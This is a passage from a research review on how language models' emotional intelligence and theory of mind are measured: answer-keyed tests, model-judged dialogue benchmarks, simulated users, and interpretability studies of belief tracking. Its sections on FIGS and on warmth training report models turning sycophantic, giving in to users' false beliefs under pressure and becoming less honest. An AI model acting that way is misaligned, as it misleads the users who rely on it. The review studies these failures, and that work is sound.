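SECEU would use the straight-line distance, √(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1. On EQ-Bench, giving every emotion the same rating would score only 2 here. Ratings of 4, 2, 2 and 0 would also score 7, because only the proportions count. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that thinks Ana is furious from one that thinks she is mildly annoyed.

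Final EQ-Bench scores run up to 100, and random answers earn about 0. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 came first with 62.5, and Curie scored 9.3, so the test separated strong models from weak ones much better than SECEU did. Its scores correlated .97 with MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Paech took this as evidence that EQ-Bench captures broad intelligence, but such a high correlation also makes it harder to show that the test measures anything specific to emotions. There is no human average because no people took the test. Paech expected scores to bunch together as models approached the limits of the answer key.

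### Are human tests suitable for models?

The models may have seen the STEU and STEM items in training, because the items are in an online supplement to MacCann and Roberts's *New Paradigms for Assessing Emotional Intelligence*. Copyright prevents researchers from reprinting the GECo Regulation items, so copies are presumably rarer, yet the models did better on that test than on the STEU or STEM. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain the whole lead.

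*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends rewording well-known items and comparing parallel versions. But *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, notes that new items may not measure the intended ability and that researchers rarely check. New items can also seem plausible and still be flawed. ChatGPT-4's version of the STEM, for example, was very easy.

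Another objection is that the STEU builds in Western rules about showing emotion. Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI*, a critique funded by the company Inflection AI. Schlegel and colleagues accept that answers from tests developed in Australia and Switzerland may be wrong elsewhere. There is also some evidence, not based on comparing countries, that the right answer depends on who is involved. Fang and colleagues asked nine annotators which answers might reasonably vary with a person's background, and then removed nine of the 42 STEU items and nine of the 44 STEM items. Researchers could write separate keys for different cultures, but a single score could then no longer rank models for every culture.

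A more fundamental doubt is whether these tests measure skill or only knowledge. In one of MacCann's studies, emotional intelligence correlated .73 with crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge such as vocabulary). *On the Construct Validity of Performance-Based Emotion Recognition Tests* reports that emotion recognition tests correlated strongly with vocabulary and general knowledge but not with people's social and emotional functioning. Language models are trained on more text about emotions than any person has read, so they should do well on any test that depends on such knowledge.

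Schlegel and colleagues reply that accurate knowledge of emotions is necessary, though not sufficient, for helping people, and that a model can apply it without getting tired or upset. The human evidence is mixed. MacCann found that volunteers with higher STEU and STEM scores were less anxious, but in a study of students neither score was related to loneliness, life satisfaction or stress. The link is weaker still for models, since *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) found that models good at perceiving emotions often failed to stay empathetic in conversation.

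Parks and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Dalal and colleagues, who gave language models the STEU and a self-report questionnaire about emotional traits. Many of the questionnaire's statements presuppose that the respondent has feelings and a stable self, so a model's ratings may not describe anything. This objection is convincing, and *EmoBench* (2024) also rejects self-report for language models. The objection does not apply to the STEU, where the model reasons about somebody else, but it partly applies to GECo Regulation, where the respondent imagines being irritated or sad.

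Parks and colleagues want new tests that use multi-turn conversations, include voices and faces as well as text, and involve psychologists throughout. They also want separate scores for each ability and penalties for harmful advice. Most of this would help, but the penalties would mix ability with good conduct, because a model can understand someone's fear and still exploit it.

### Signs of a ceiling

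*Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) found that GPT-4o scored above typical human performance on the STEU. The highest published STEU score seems to be Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 90.9%, which Fang and colleagues reported in October 2025. The model missed three of the 33 questions left after nine disputed items were removed. There seem to be no published STEU scores for the leading models of late 2026, but they have little room to improve.

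The few answers still marked wrong may not be errors. Parks and colleagues report that Dalal and colleagues had people judge some of the models' "wrong" STEU answers, and that some of these seemed reasonable. Once a model misses only a handful of items, a higher score may just mean closer agreement with the theory behind the key.

A high score can also drop when a model is given irrelevant information about its user. Fang and colleagues repeated the test after adding a description of an invented user to the model's memory. The questions were about other people, so the description should have made no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 90.9% to 80.1% when the user was wealthy and well connected, and to 77.4% when the user was disadvantaged. Scores changed significantly for 11 of the 15 models, mostly for the worse. These changes weaken the argument that models apply their knowledge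 of emotions more consistently than people do, and they matter for assistants that remember their users.

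## Judging emotional skill in open conversation

A test with an answer key can show whether a model can identify how someone probably feels about a promotion, but not how it would reply to that person. Many replies could be good, and no key can list them all. Researchers therefore often show a judge two models' replies to the same message and ask which is better. The judge can be a person, but is more often another language model, which can compare thousands of replies cheaply.

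### How comparisons become ratings

The Elo system, originally a way of ranking chess players, turns many such comparisons into one number per model. If model A has the rating Ra and model B has the rating Rb, A's expected score against B is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Models with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of 100 points raises this to 64%, 200 points to 76% and 400 points to 91%. After each comparison, both ratings move towards the result:

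new rating = old rating + K × (result − E)

K controls how much ratings change after each result. If K is 32, a model rated 100 points above its opponent gains about 12 points for a win and loses about 20 for a defeat, because it was expected to win.

Only the gaps between ratings matter, since adding 500 points to every rating would not change any prediction. A high rating therefore shows that the judge preferred this model to the others in the same pool, not that the model is good at comforting people. For the same reason, ratings from different tests are not comparable.

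### FACET: recognising a feeling and responding to it

*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, from May 2026, combines both kinds of test. Its benchmark, FACET, has 480 items, each in English and Chinese. Language models drafted most of them, and psychologists and psychotherapists rewrote and filtered them. Five of the ten tasks have an answer key:

| Task | What the model has to do |
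|---|---|
| Apparent emotion | Name the feeling that someone openly expresses |
| Hidden emotion | Name the feeling behind a polite or sarcastic remark |
| Emotion prediction | Work out how someone will feel from the situation alone |
| Social adequacy | Choose the best response to a social dilemma |
| Crisis recognition | Place a case on a five-level scale of suicide risk |

In the other five, the model replies to someone who describes a problem, and a judge compares its reply with another model's. The judge considers whether the reply has a tone that suits the person's mood, shows understanding, helps the person explore their feelings, gives useful advice and sounds natural.

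These are the English results for the nine models, all from 2025. The first three columns show the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | All keyed tasks | Hidden emotion | Crisis recognition | Dialogue rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 46.9 | 23.3 | 51.7 | 1263 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0 | 25.8 | 48.9 | 1164 |
| GLM-4.5 | 43.7 | 24.7 | 45.6 | 1150 |
| Grok-4 | 47.1 | 30.6 | 48.3 | 1089 |
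| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 49.7 | 30.8 | 56.7 | 1080 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.4 | 33.3 | 58.3 | 1079 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.4 | 38.3 | 72.2 | 1041 |
| GPT-5 | 53.8 | 31.9 | 64.4 | 949 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.8 | 24.2 | 41.7 | 891 |

GPT-5 came second on the keyed tasks (53.78%) but eighth in dialogue, while Kimi-K2 came first in dialogue with only 46.89% on the keyed tasks. Across all nine models, the correlation between the two scores was about −.08, so skill at recognising emotions did not predict the dialogue rating. Nine models are too few to show that the two abilities are generally unrelated.

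GPT-5's ratings also varied widely between the dialogue tasks, which its average doesn't show. In English, it came second for the usefulness of its advice, with a rating of 1474, but last for matching the person's mood (653) and for sounding natural (604). In one of the Chinese conversations, a woman prepares an anniversary dinner, and her husband comes home late without a gift. He had recently reminded a colleague about his wife's birthday. Doubao's reply addressed this contrast, which probably hurt her most. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then gave a list of ways to raise the matter with him.

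No model identified more than 38.3% of hidden emotions correctly in English, though GPT-5 and Gemini got about 60% right when the speaker expressed the feeling openly. In one hidden-emotion item, Mary catches her husband deleting messages from an ex-girlfriend. He denies it, and she asks whether she should leave the two of them to their happy chat. The correct label is dissatisfaction or anger.

The scoring probably exaggerates the weakness. Models had to choose from 62 emotions, including anger, annoyance, irritability, resentment and dissatisfaction, and got no credit for a near-synonym. The researchers also chose the labels partly for their relevance to emotional expression in Chinese, which may help explain why every model did worse on hidden emotions in English.

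Scores for crisis recognition varied more between models than scores for the other cognitive tasks, ranging from 41.7% to 72.2% in English and from 33.9% to 77.2% in Chinese. Guessing would score 20%. Most models tended to overestimate the risk when the signs conflicted, for example when someone complained about stress at work but was looking forward to a holiday. This is safer than missing a real emergency, but it could drive away people who just want to talk about a bad week.

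### Why the ratings imply 14% when GPT-5 won 1.4%

According to the Elo formula, GPT-5 should have an expected score of about 14% against Kimi-K2 in English:

1/(1 + 10^((1263 − 949)/400)) ≈ 0.14

GPT-5 won only 1.43% of their direct comparisons that did not end in a draw. Part of the difference comes from the draws, which the formula counts as half a win. For example, if GPT-5 won 1 of 100 comparisons, lost 69 and drew 30, its win rate without draws would be 1/70, or 1.43%, but its score with draws would be 16%. The number of draws in this example is invented, so draws may explain more or less of the real difference.

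FACET uses TrueSkill rather than plain Elo. TrueSkill estimates each model's ability and the uncertainty of that estimate, and FACET's version moves the ratings further when the judge rates an advantage as overwhelming rather than slight. The Elo formula can therefore only approximate the win rates.

A single rating summarises a model's results against every opponent, so it may misrepresent how some pairs of models compare. GPT-5 won 24.9% of its decided comparisons with DeepSeek-R1 but 8.7% of those with Doubao, although DeepSeek-R1 was rated higher than Doubao. Direct results are a better guide to how two particular models compare.

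### Who judged the dialogues

The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the nine models being tested. To choose it, the researchers compared seven models' judgements with those of three psychologists on 75 questions. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5's agreement with the psychologists was slightly higher overall than Gemini's (0.67 against 0.64), but lower on whether a reply sounded natural (0.43 against 0.57). Gemini's agreement also varied less across the five tasks.

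All seven candidates agreed with the experts least on naturalness, which matters for the ranking because naturalness was GPT-5's weakest task. The paper describes how "users" perceive formulaic replies, but Gemini produced the ratings and the people in the scenarios were fictional.

### EQ-Bench 3

The first version of EQ-Bench had an answer key, and Paech warned that model judges may favour long answers and writing that resembles their own. EQ-Bench 3 uses a model judge anyway, because it tests how a model behaves in a difficult conversation, which the first version could not do. The EQ-Bench website lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, as the judge.

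The test has 45 scenarios, such as a conflict in a relationship or at work. In most of them, the model plays a part in a conversation with three pre-written messages, and in others it analyses a situation. The judge compares the replies on eight criteria, including empathy, depth of insight, social dexterity and whether the model validates or challenges the person appropriately. As in FACET, a clear win counts for more than a narrow one. The website also has scores for traits such as warmth and moralising, but these don't affect the rating.

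LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists only two models for Paech's test. xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking has 1586 points, one more than the ordinary version of Grok 4.1, which gives it an expected score of 50.1% against that version under the Elo formula. With only these two models listed, the ranking is almost no use for judging the leading models of late 2026.

### Length, flattery and style

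To reduce bias, FACET removed the models' names and had Gemini judge each pair of replies twice, in opposite orders. Judges often favour the reply in a particular position. To counter any preference for length, FACET also took one level of advantage from English replies of 300 to 480 words and required longer ones to be much better to win.

Removing names doesn't stop a judge from preferring replies that resemble its own. Gemini placed itself seventh in English and third in Chinese, but it may still have favoured models with a similar style. EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* includes Judgemark, a test of judges that separately measures a judge's bias towards itself and towards models from the same family. However, Judgemark covers creative writing, and the bias could be different for emotional support.

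Flattery is harder to deal with than length because it can't be measured by counting words. The judge in *Sentipolis* (2026), a system for simulating social life, is instructed not to give credit for excessive flattery, generic sympathy or claims about feelings that the text doesn't support. These rules are sensible, but a judge can misapply them, so its verdicts still need checking against people's.

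The test's designers also chose some of the preferences it rewards. FACET's rules favour everyday language and penalise numbered lists, which suits a person hiding in bed while their parents argue. Someone who must decide that day about a parent's heart operation might prefer a list.

People can judge replies too. In *HUMAINE*, a test by Prolific, which recruits people for research studies, participants talk to models and compare them. A language model only helps to analyse the conversations. But a human judge still has to guess what somebody else wanted. Pareto's *Introducing AttuneBench* argues that only the person in the conversation knows what they felt and what kind of response they wanted.

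Pareto's test therefore uses 200 real conversations in which the participants recorded their own emotions during the exchange. According to *Analysis*, a page of its results, eleven models scored between 49.7 and 54.9, with Claude Opus 4.6 first. Self-reports remove the need to guess what someone felt, but all the conversations came from twelve people, which is a small sample for ranking models with such close scores.

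### Simulated users whose mood changes

EQ-Bench 3 uses pre-written messages, so the person's next message is the same whether the model has just been kind or rude. Simulated users can react to what the model says. In *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025), a language model plays a person with a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from the model being tested, the simulator updates a number for how the person feels, writes out the thoughts behind the change and then answers in character.

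*EIBench* (2026) tracks anger and trust separately, with rules for how far they may move after each reply:

| Reply | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Acknowledges the person's point in a generic way, or makes a small mistake | 1 to 2 |
| Addresses the actual concern, or clearly mishandles it | 3 to 5 |
| Changes the person's attitude, or provokes a strong negative reaction | 6 to 8 |

The simulated person's tone then follows the updated state, so an assistant that mishandles a complaint faces an angrier person. A comforting strategy loses its effect after the second or third use, which makes it harder to succeed by apologising repeatedly.

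In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), the model acts as a customer service agent that has to follow a company's policy. Each simulated customer has an emotional state and a level of politeness, urgency and trust. If the agent ignores a customer's emotional needs, the customer can leave unsatisfied before the agent solves the problem.

The mood scores still depend on a language model's judgement, because the user is simulated. The *EIBench* simulator also has instructions to penalise long replies and lecturing, so it shares some style preferences with FACET's judge.

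Developers can use such scores for training as well as testing. *RLVER* (2025) rewards a model according to the simulated user's emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100. This risks teaching the model to agree with people, because that is often the easiest way to make them feel better.

### Kindness without agreement

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model endorses a user's mistake or gives praise that the facts don't support. A test that scores only the user's mood could reward sycophancy, but treating every sign of sympathy as sycophancy would favour cold models.

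Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, score sycophancy and sympathy separately. In their running example, a team leader is frustrated because a colleague missed a deadline. The leader believes it was deliberate and asks for help with a complaint. A good reply acknowledges the frustration and says that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. There are two ways to fail:

- **Sycophancy:** the model says the delay was deliberate because the user insists. If the user later produces a message in which the colleague admits it, however, the model should change its mind.
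- **Poor validation:** the model corrects the complaint without mentioning the frustration, or exaggerates it by calling the user traumatised.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight widely used models on a benchmark of 500 scenarios. In each scenario, a simulated user sends five messages, adapting to each reply, and a language model then judges the whole conversation. The models tended to give in to the user under sustained pressure. Instructing them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy but made their replies colder.

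This is evidence that the problem persists in widely used models. However, the failure rates probably overstate how often it happens in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two candidates for each scenario and, when another model failed only one, kept that one.

### Does training for warmth make models less accurate?

FIGS shows that models have trouble combining honesty with sympathy, but it does not show that warmth causes sycophancy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether it does in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer tone without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared them with the original models on factual and medical questions, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

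The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. For instance, if a user said that they felt down and thought the Earth was flat, a warm model might say it was sorry they felt sad and agree that the Earth is flat.

To check whether the training itself had damaged the models, regardless of tone, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of them on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also matched the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on knowledge. A developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

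*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) disputes this explanation. The researchers trained three models on a larger set of the same kind of conversations, leaving the original replies unchanged. These models often declined as much as the warm ones. On a test of common falsehoods, for example, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74% to 65% with either kind of training. The researchers attribute the declines to the mismatch between long chats and short factual questions.

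The two results are compatible. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations, and two of their models have only about 8 billion parameters, so the training may have done more general damage. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison only on larger models. Unchanged ChatGPT replies are also a different control from cold ones, since they may already be fairly warm.

In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues used training examples that resembled the test questions. One version of the examples was always warm. The other matched the tone to the task, with direct answers in mathematics, firm answers to users with wrong beliefs and warm answers in emotional support. Most of the damage disappeared, but not on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The table shows how often the models were honest.

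| Model | Original | Always warm | Tone matched to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

All three models became less honest when trained to be warm all the time, and constant warmth was worse for honesty than a suitable tone. This supports part of the original concern, though less firmly than the table suggests. In the first experiment, the warm models were more honest than those trained on unchanged replies. In the second, GPT-4o wrote separate answers for each version, so the versions may differ in content as well as tone.

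Warmth therefore doesn't have to make a model less accurate, but training it to be warm in every situation is risky. Neither study shows how large this risk is with the more elaborate training leading developers use.

### Measuring the effect on the user

All these tests score the model's words or a simulated reaction to them. Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation*, propose to measure what a conversation does to the user. They define psychological competence as the ability to support a person's thinking, understanding of emotions and decisions in a way that suits the person and the situation. In their July 2026 paper, they divide it into five areas:

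- **Context sensitivity:** recognising the user's situation, including whether they are vulnerable and whether the question has a right answer.
- **Emotional responsiveness:** responding to the user's feelings in a suitable tone.
- **Social cognition:** avoiding signals that make the system seem more authoritative than it is.
- **Behavioural influence:** helping users reach their own decisions instead of steering them.
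- **Developmental sensitivity:** adjusting to children, older people and others who may react differently.

Suppose a user says that a colleague is trying to undermine them. A reply that agrees and recommends confronting the colleague may please the user but make them more certain of a mistaken belief. A more competent reply would acknowledge the hurt, mention other possible explanations and let the user decide what to do.

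Economides and colleagues suggest three ways to measure this. Language models could judge replies to prepared scenarios before release, panels of experts could rate conversations once the system is in use, and psychological questionnaires could follow users over time. They present no test or data, and several of them run or advise companies in related fields. The first two methods still involve judging replies, and only the third would show whether users made better decisions or became more confident without good reason.

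Following users over time is especially important for companion chatbots, which people may talk to every day. Economides and colleagues cite emerging evidence that these chatbots can increase emotional dependency. A test of single conversations can't detect this, because each reply may be kind, accurate and welcome while the user gradually stops turning to friends. But frequent use of a chatbot doesn't prove that it causes harm, since lonely people may be more likely to seek one out. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to measure people's loneliness before they start using a chatbot and later compare them with similar people who didn't use one.

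## Do correct answers rest on a model of other minds?

The tests described so far mostly measure whether a language model gives the right answer, not how it reaches that answer. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue that researchers disagree about theory of mind in these models largely because some ask whether a model's answers match people's, while others ask whether the model works them out the way people do.

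Hu and colleagues develop Ullman's comparison with multiplication. Suppose a program only looks up products in a stored table, and its owner adds a row whenever it fails. Its score will rise, but it will never learn to multiply. Hu and colleagues worry that something similar happens with models that outsiders can use only through a company's servers, because the company can train the models on questions they got wrong.

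"This model has theory of mind" can therefore mean three things, each stronger than the one before:

1. The model's answers about mental states match people's.
2. It reaches those answers by the same computation as people.
3. That computation is a theory, meaning a general model of how beliefs and desires cause actions, which also works backwards from actions to beliefs and desires.

The high scores Kosinski reported support the first claim, while Ullman's altered stories are evidence about the second, so both researchers could be right. Hu and colleagues think tests should aim at the computation, but psychologists disagree about what computation people use. Some think people use a theory, some think they imagine what they would do in another person's place, and some think they read certain mental states directly from visible cues. If people don't use a theory, a model could lack one and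 still reason much as they do.

### Clever Hans

Psychologists have faced the same problem with animals. In Germany in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine, and he could perform even when his trainer was away. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

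The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells this story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a written version of a 2025 lecture. Mitchell's principles for testing unfamiliar minds include:

- watching for one's own tendency to see human qualities in animals and machines;
- designing control experiments for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour;
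- varying the test items;
- investigating the mechanism behind the score.

Research on babies shows how long it can take to settle whether a simpler cue explains a result. In a 2007 study, babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and nearly all of them reached for the helper. In 2012, other researchers noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the babies preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The original researchers disputed this explanation, and in 2024 a repeat of the experiment in 37 laboratories found no clear preference for the helper.

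Mitchell's group asked three reasoning models to solve puzzles about coloured grids and state the rule they had used. When the models solved a puzzle correctly, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. A stated rule may differ from the process that produced the answer, but the result shows that a correct answer is weaker evidence of understanding in these models than in people.

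### The same problem with fruit and films

A model with a general theory of how minds work should reason the same way when only the surface of a problem changes. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two matching tasks.

In the first, Jason stands next to a closed box, about fifty steps from a covered basket. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside either, but he has beliefs about the contents, and he likes at least one of the two fruits. GPT-4o has to predict which container he will open. He should choose the box, because it is closer, unless he thinks it holds only a fruit he dislikes.

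In the second task, someone at a foreign film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or both. The earlier film corresponds to the box and the later one to the basket, so every situation in one task has an exact counterpart in the other.

Muchovej and colleagues tested GPT-4o on all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents in each of two tasks. In both, its predictions agreed best with a rule-based model based on beliefs, desires and costs, which suggests that GPT-4o was using all three. But its answers to matching questions often differed. The researchers also told it what the character did and asked it to infer the character's beliefs, desires or both.

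| What GPT-4o had to infer | Correlation between the two tasks |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | .78 |
| Actions | .48 |
| Beliefs and desires together | .39 |
| Desires | .18 |

A third test checked whether the states of mind GPT-4o inferred from actions were consistent with the actions it predicted from states of mind. For example, if it reads that Jason crossed the room and infers that he dislikes apples, it should also predict that Jason would cross the room if he disliked apples. GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect agreement the researchers required, even under a lenient rule that accepted any inferred state of mind from which it would predict the observed action.

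The failure is evidence against a general theory, but the size of the failure is uncertain. Most of the correct predictions are "box" or "the nearer film", so the correlation for actions depends partly on how confident GPT-4o was in choices it got right both times. Fifty steps and an 85-minute wait are also different burdens, and a sensible person might accept one more readily than the other. The researchers compared GPT-4o with a rule-based model of human reasoning instead of giving people both tasks, so nobody knows how consistent people would be.

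The study also tested only one model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and required it to answer without reasoning first. Muchovej and colleagues limit their conclusion to GPT-4o in their 2025 conference abstract, but extend it to current language models generally in the full paper. There seem to be no published results for newer models on the two tasks. Reasoning models might do much better, since they could work out the costs and preferences explicitly each time.

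### Writing out who believes what

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) examines the reasoning steps that should lead to an answer. In its example, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but also attribute to him the belief that Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. That can't be right, because Bob doesn't know she moved it.

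In May 2026, the researchers published a test of this with 895 short stories. The model lists the facts of each story, what each character believes and what characters believe about each other's beliefs. A judge, GPT-5, compares this list with a reference list. The score, called F1, combines the proportion of the model's entries that match the reference with the proportion of reference entries that the model found. The models also answered ordinary multiple-choice questions about the same stories in a separate test. These are the results for five of the nine models:

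| Model | Facts of the story | Characters' beliefs about the world | Beliefs about other people's beliefs | Ordinary questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5 | 52.9 | 54.9 | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.8 | 51.5 | 46.5 | 77.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.1 | 48.0 | 48.9 | 54.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 86.1 | 42.3 | 50.0 | 71.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1 | 45.0 | 31.4 | 60.8% |

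The models scored much lower on what individual characters believed about the facts of the story than on the facts themselves. Adding another layer of belief made much less difference, which agrees with the finding by You and colleagues that the number of layers is a poor measure of difficulty. Gemma 3 27B came second of the nine models at listing facts and beliefs overall but last on the ordinary questions, so the two tests measure partly different things.

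In a second task, the models received the correct beliefs and labelled seven properties of each, such as whether it was true. They had particular trouble saying whether information was private, shared by some characters or public. They were right 56% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for always choosing the most common label.

The best overall F1 score for listing facts and beliefs was only 61.6, but this probably understates the models' ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and its lists scored 72.9 against human-written ones for 21 stories. Replacing GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge raised scores by 14 to 19 points. A missing entry also doesn't show that a model was unaware of the belief, since a person asked to list every belief in a story would probably leave some out too.

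Entries that contradict the story are better evidence. Bawatneh and colleagues found cases in which a model answered every ordinary question about a story correctly but recorded that a character knew about an event that had happened in their absence. Either the correct answers came from something other than the written list, or the model's understanding changed between requests.

### How far word patterns go

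Another possibility is that models answer false-belief questions by using patterns in how people write. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of people's behaviour such patterns can explain. It used 41 models whose weights are public, the largest with about 32 billion parameters.

The 192 passages are stories in which an object is moved while the main character is either present or away. Each passage stops just before naming a location, for example at "John thinks the book is in the". The researchers recorded the probability that a model assigned to the original location and to the new one. A model is sensitive to what John knows if it assigns the original location a higher probability when he was away than when he saw the move.

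Only 14 of the 41 models showed this sensitivity reliably. The best model chose the right place 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for 613 people who each completed one passage. Larger models generally did better. But even after the researchers controlled for any model's probabilities, what the character knew still helped to predict people's answers, so the models accounted for only part of how people answered.

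Both people and models were also more likely to choose the original place after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", whatever John had seen. The effect in people was about as large as the average effect in the models. Trott and colleagues suggest that writers often use "thinks" for beliefs that are uncertain or false, so a reader could learn the association from text alone. Word patterns can thus fully account for this tendency in people, but not for their sensitivity to what a character has seen.

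These results don't set a limit on what language models can do, because the researchers left out the strongest commercial models and none of the 41 they tested could reason before answering. GPT-4 had already done much better on Kosinski's similar stories. In extra tests, seven larger versions of open models all showed the sensitivity, although the best scored 73.4%. Learning from word patterns also doesn't rule out a model of minds, which may develop as a by-product, as Kosinski suggests.

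### Looking up what a character saw

Researchers can examine the internal computation of open models directly. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. It updates these lists in a series of steps, called layers, and can use the lists for earlier pieces when updating those for later ones. To test a theory of how the model reaches an answer, researchers run the model on two stories, copy some of the numbers from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as the theory predicts.

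Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, did this mainly with Llama 3 70B. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. The question is what one of them believes a container holds, and the model should answer "unknown" if the character had no way to find out. The researchers conclude that the model works roughly as follows:

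1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. Next to each drink, it stores the marks of the character and container that go with it.
3. When a question mentions Carla and her container, it looks back for the drink stored with those marks and retrieves the drink's own mark, "second".
4. It then uses this mark to look back again and fetch the word "coffee".

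To check this, they used another story with new drinks and with the characters and containers in the opposite order. In that story, the answer to the same question was the first drink, tea. They also compared stories in which one character could see what the other did with stories in which the character couldn't.

| Numbers copied from the other story | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Those at the end of the prompt, between layers 34 and 52 | Coffee becomes beer |
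| Those at the end of the prompt, after layer 56 | Coffee becomes tea |
| Those for the sentence about who can see whom, between layers 10 and 23 | "Unknown" becomes the name of the drink |

The change to beer is the most informative result because beer was the correct answer in neither story. The copied numbers therefore can't have contained an answer. They must have contained something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. Copying the numbers after layer 56 gave tea, because by then the model had replaced this reference with the word itself.

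This is good evidence that the model follows a procedure that works for different names, containers and drinks, rather than recalling a similar story. However, much of the procedure would be just as useful for remembering which person owns which car. The part most specific to minds uses the sentence about who can see whom, but that sentence states outright what Hu and colleagues would want a model to infer. Prakash and colleagues also analysed only very simple stories that the models answered correctly, so the results don't explain failures on harder ones.

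### Belief and reality in the same place

A model that tracks beliefs must also keep them separate from the facts. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied this with sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that the models store the colour in one step and select between belief and reality in another.

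They call the first part a value slot, which is a small part of the model's internal numbers that holds a colour. They located it by swapping parts of those numbers between examples and finding the one that changed answers about Anna's belief. The same swap changed answers about the real colour 87% to 95% as strongly, depending on the model, so the slot doesn't distinguish what Anna believes from what is true.

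The second part, the router, acts when the model reaches the question. The researchers took it from a sentence about someone's belief, with a different object and colour, and copied it into a plain question about the cup. The answer changed from red to blue, the colour Anna thought the cup was, and never to the colour in the other sentence. A separate router did the opposite, changing answers about Anna's belief to the real colour.

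They also removed the routers without copying anything in. Without the belief router, the accuracy of OLMo 2 7B on questions about beliefs fell from 95.6% to 0. Without the reality router, its accuracy on questions about reality fell from 100% to 2.2%. Removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect, so the model normally depends on the routers.

The model can also base its answer about a character's belief on what that character saw. In another experiment, two people painted a cup different colours and an observer saw only one of them do it. When the researchers changed which painter the observer saw, the model's answer about the observer's belief changed in about 99% of cases. False-belief tasks are supposed to test this link between seeing and believing.

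Steele and colleagues studied models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, using questions whose answer was always a colour or a material. They note that they didn't test whether the models could predict actions from beliefs. In a companion paper, they report that the same mechanism also handles fiction, past states and things that might have been. It seems to be a general mechanism for separating what is true from other versions of events, including what someone believes.

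### A few weights with a large effect

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, changed a model's weights, the numbers set by training, instead of its response to one story. A small model has billions of weights. They looked for those that mattered a lot for false-belief stories but less for predicting ordinary text, and replaced each with an average value.

In Llama 3 8B, the researchers changed at most 0.003% of the weights in the affected parts of the model. Its average score on Kosinski's tasks fell from 61.7% to 49.0%, while changing the same number of randomly chosen weights had no such effect. Their other results suggest a more ordinary explanation than that these weights store theory of mind.

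The altered models also became worse at repeating a passage word for word, and most did worse on a test of academic knowledge. The weights were important for rotary position embedding, a common method of encoding where each word is in a text. A model that represents word order poorly will struggle with a story that depends on somebody leaving before an object moves. Jamba, which does not use this method, had no comparable set of weights, and its score rose slightly after the change.

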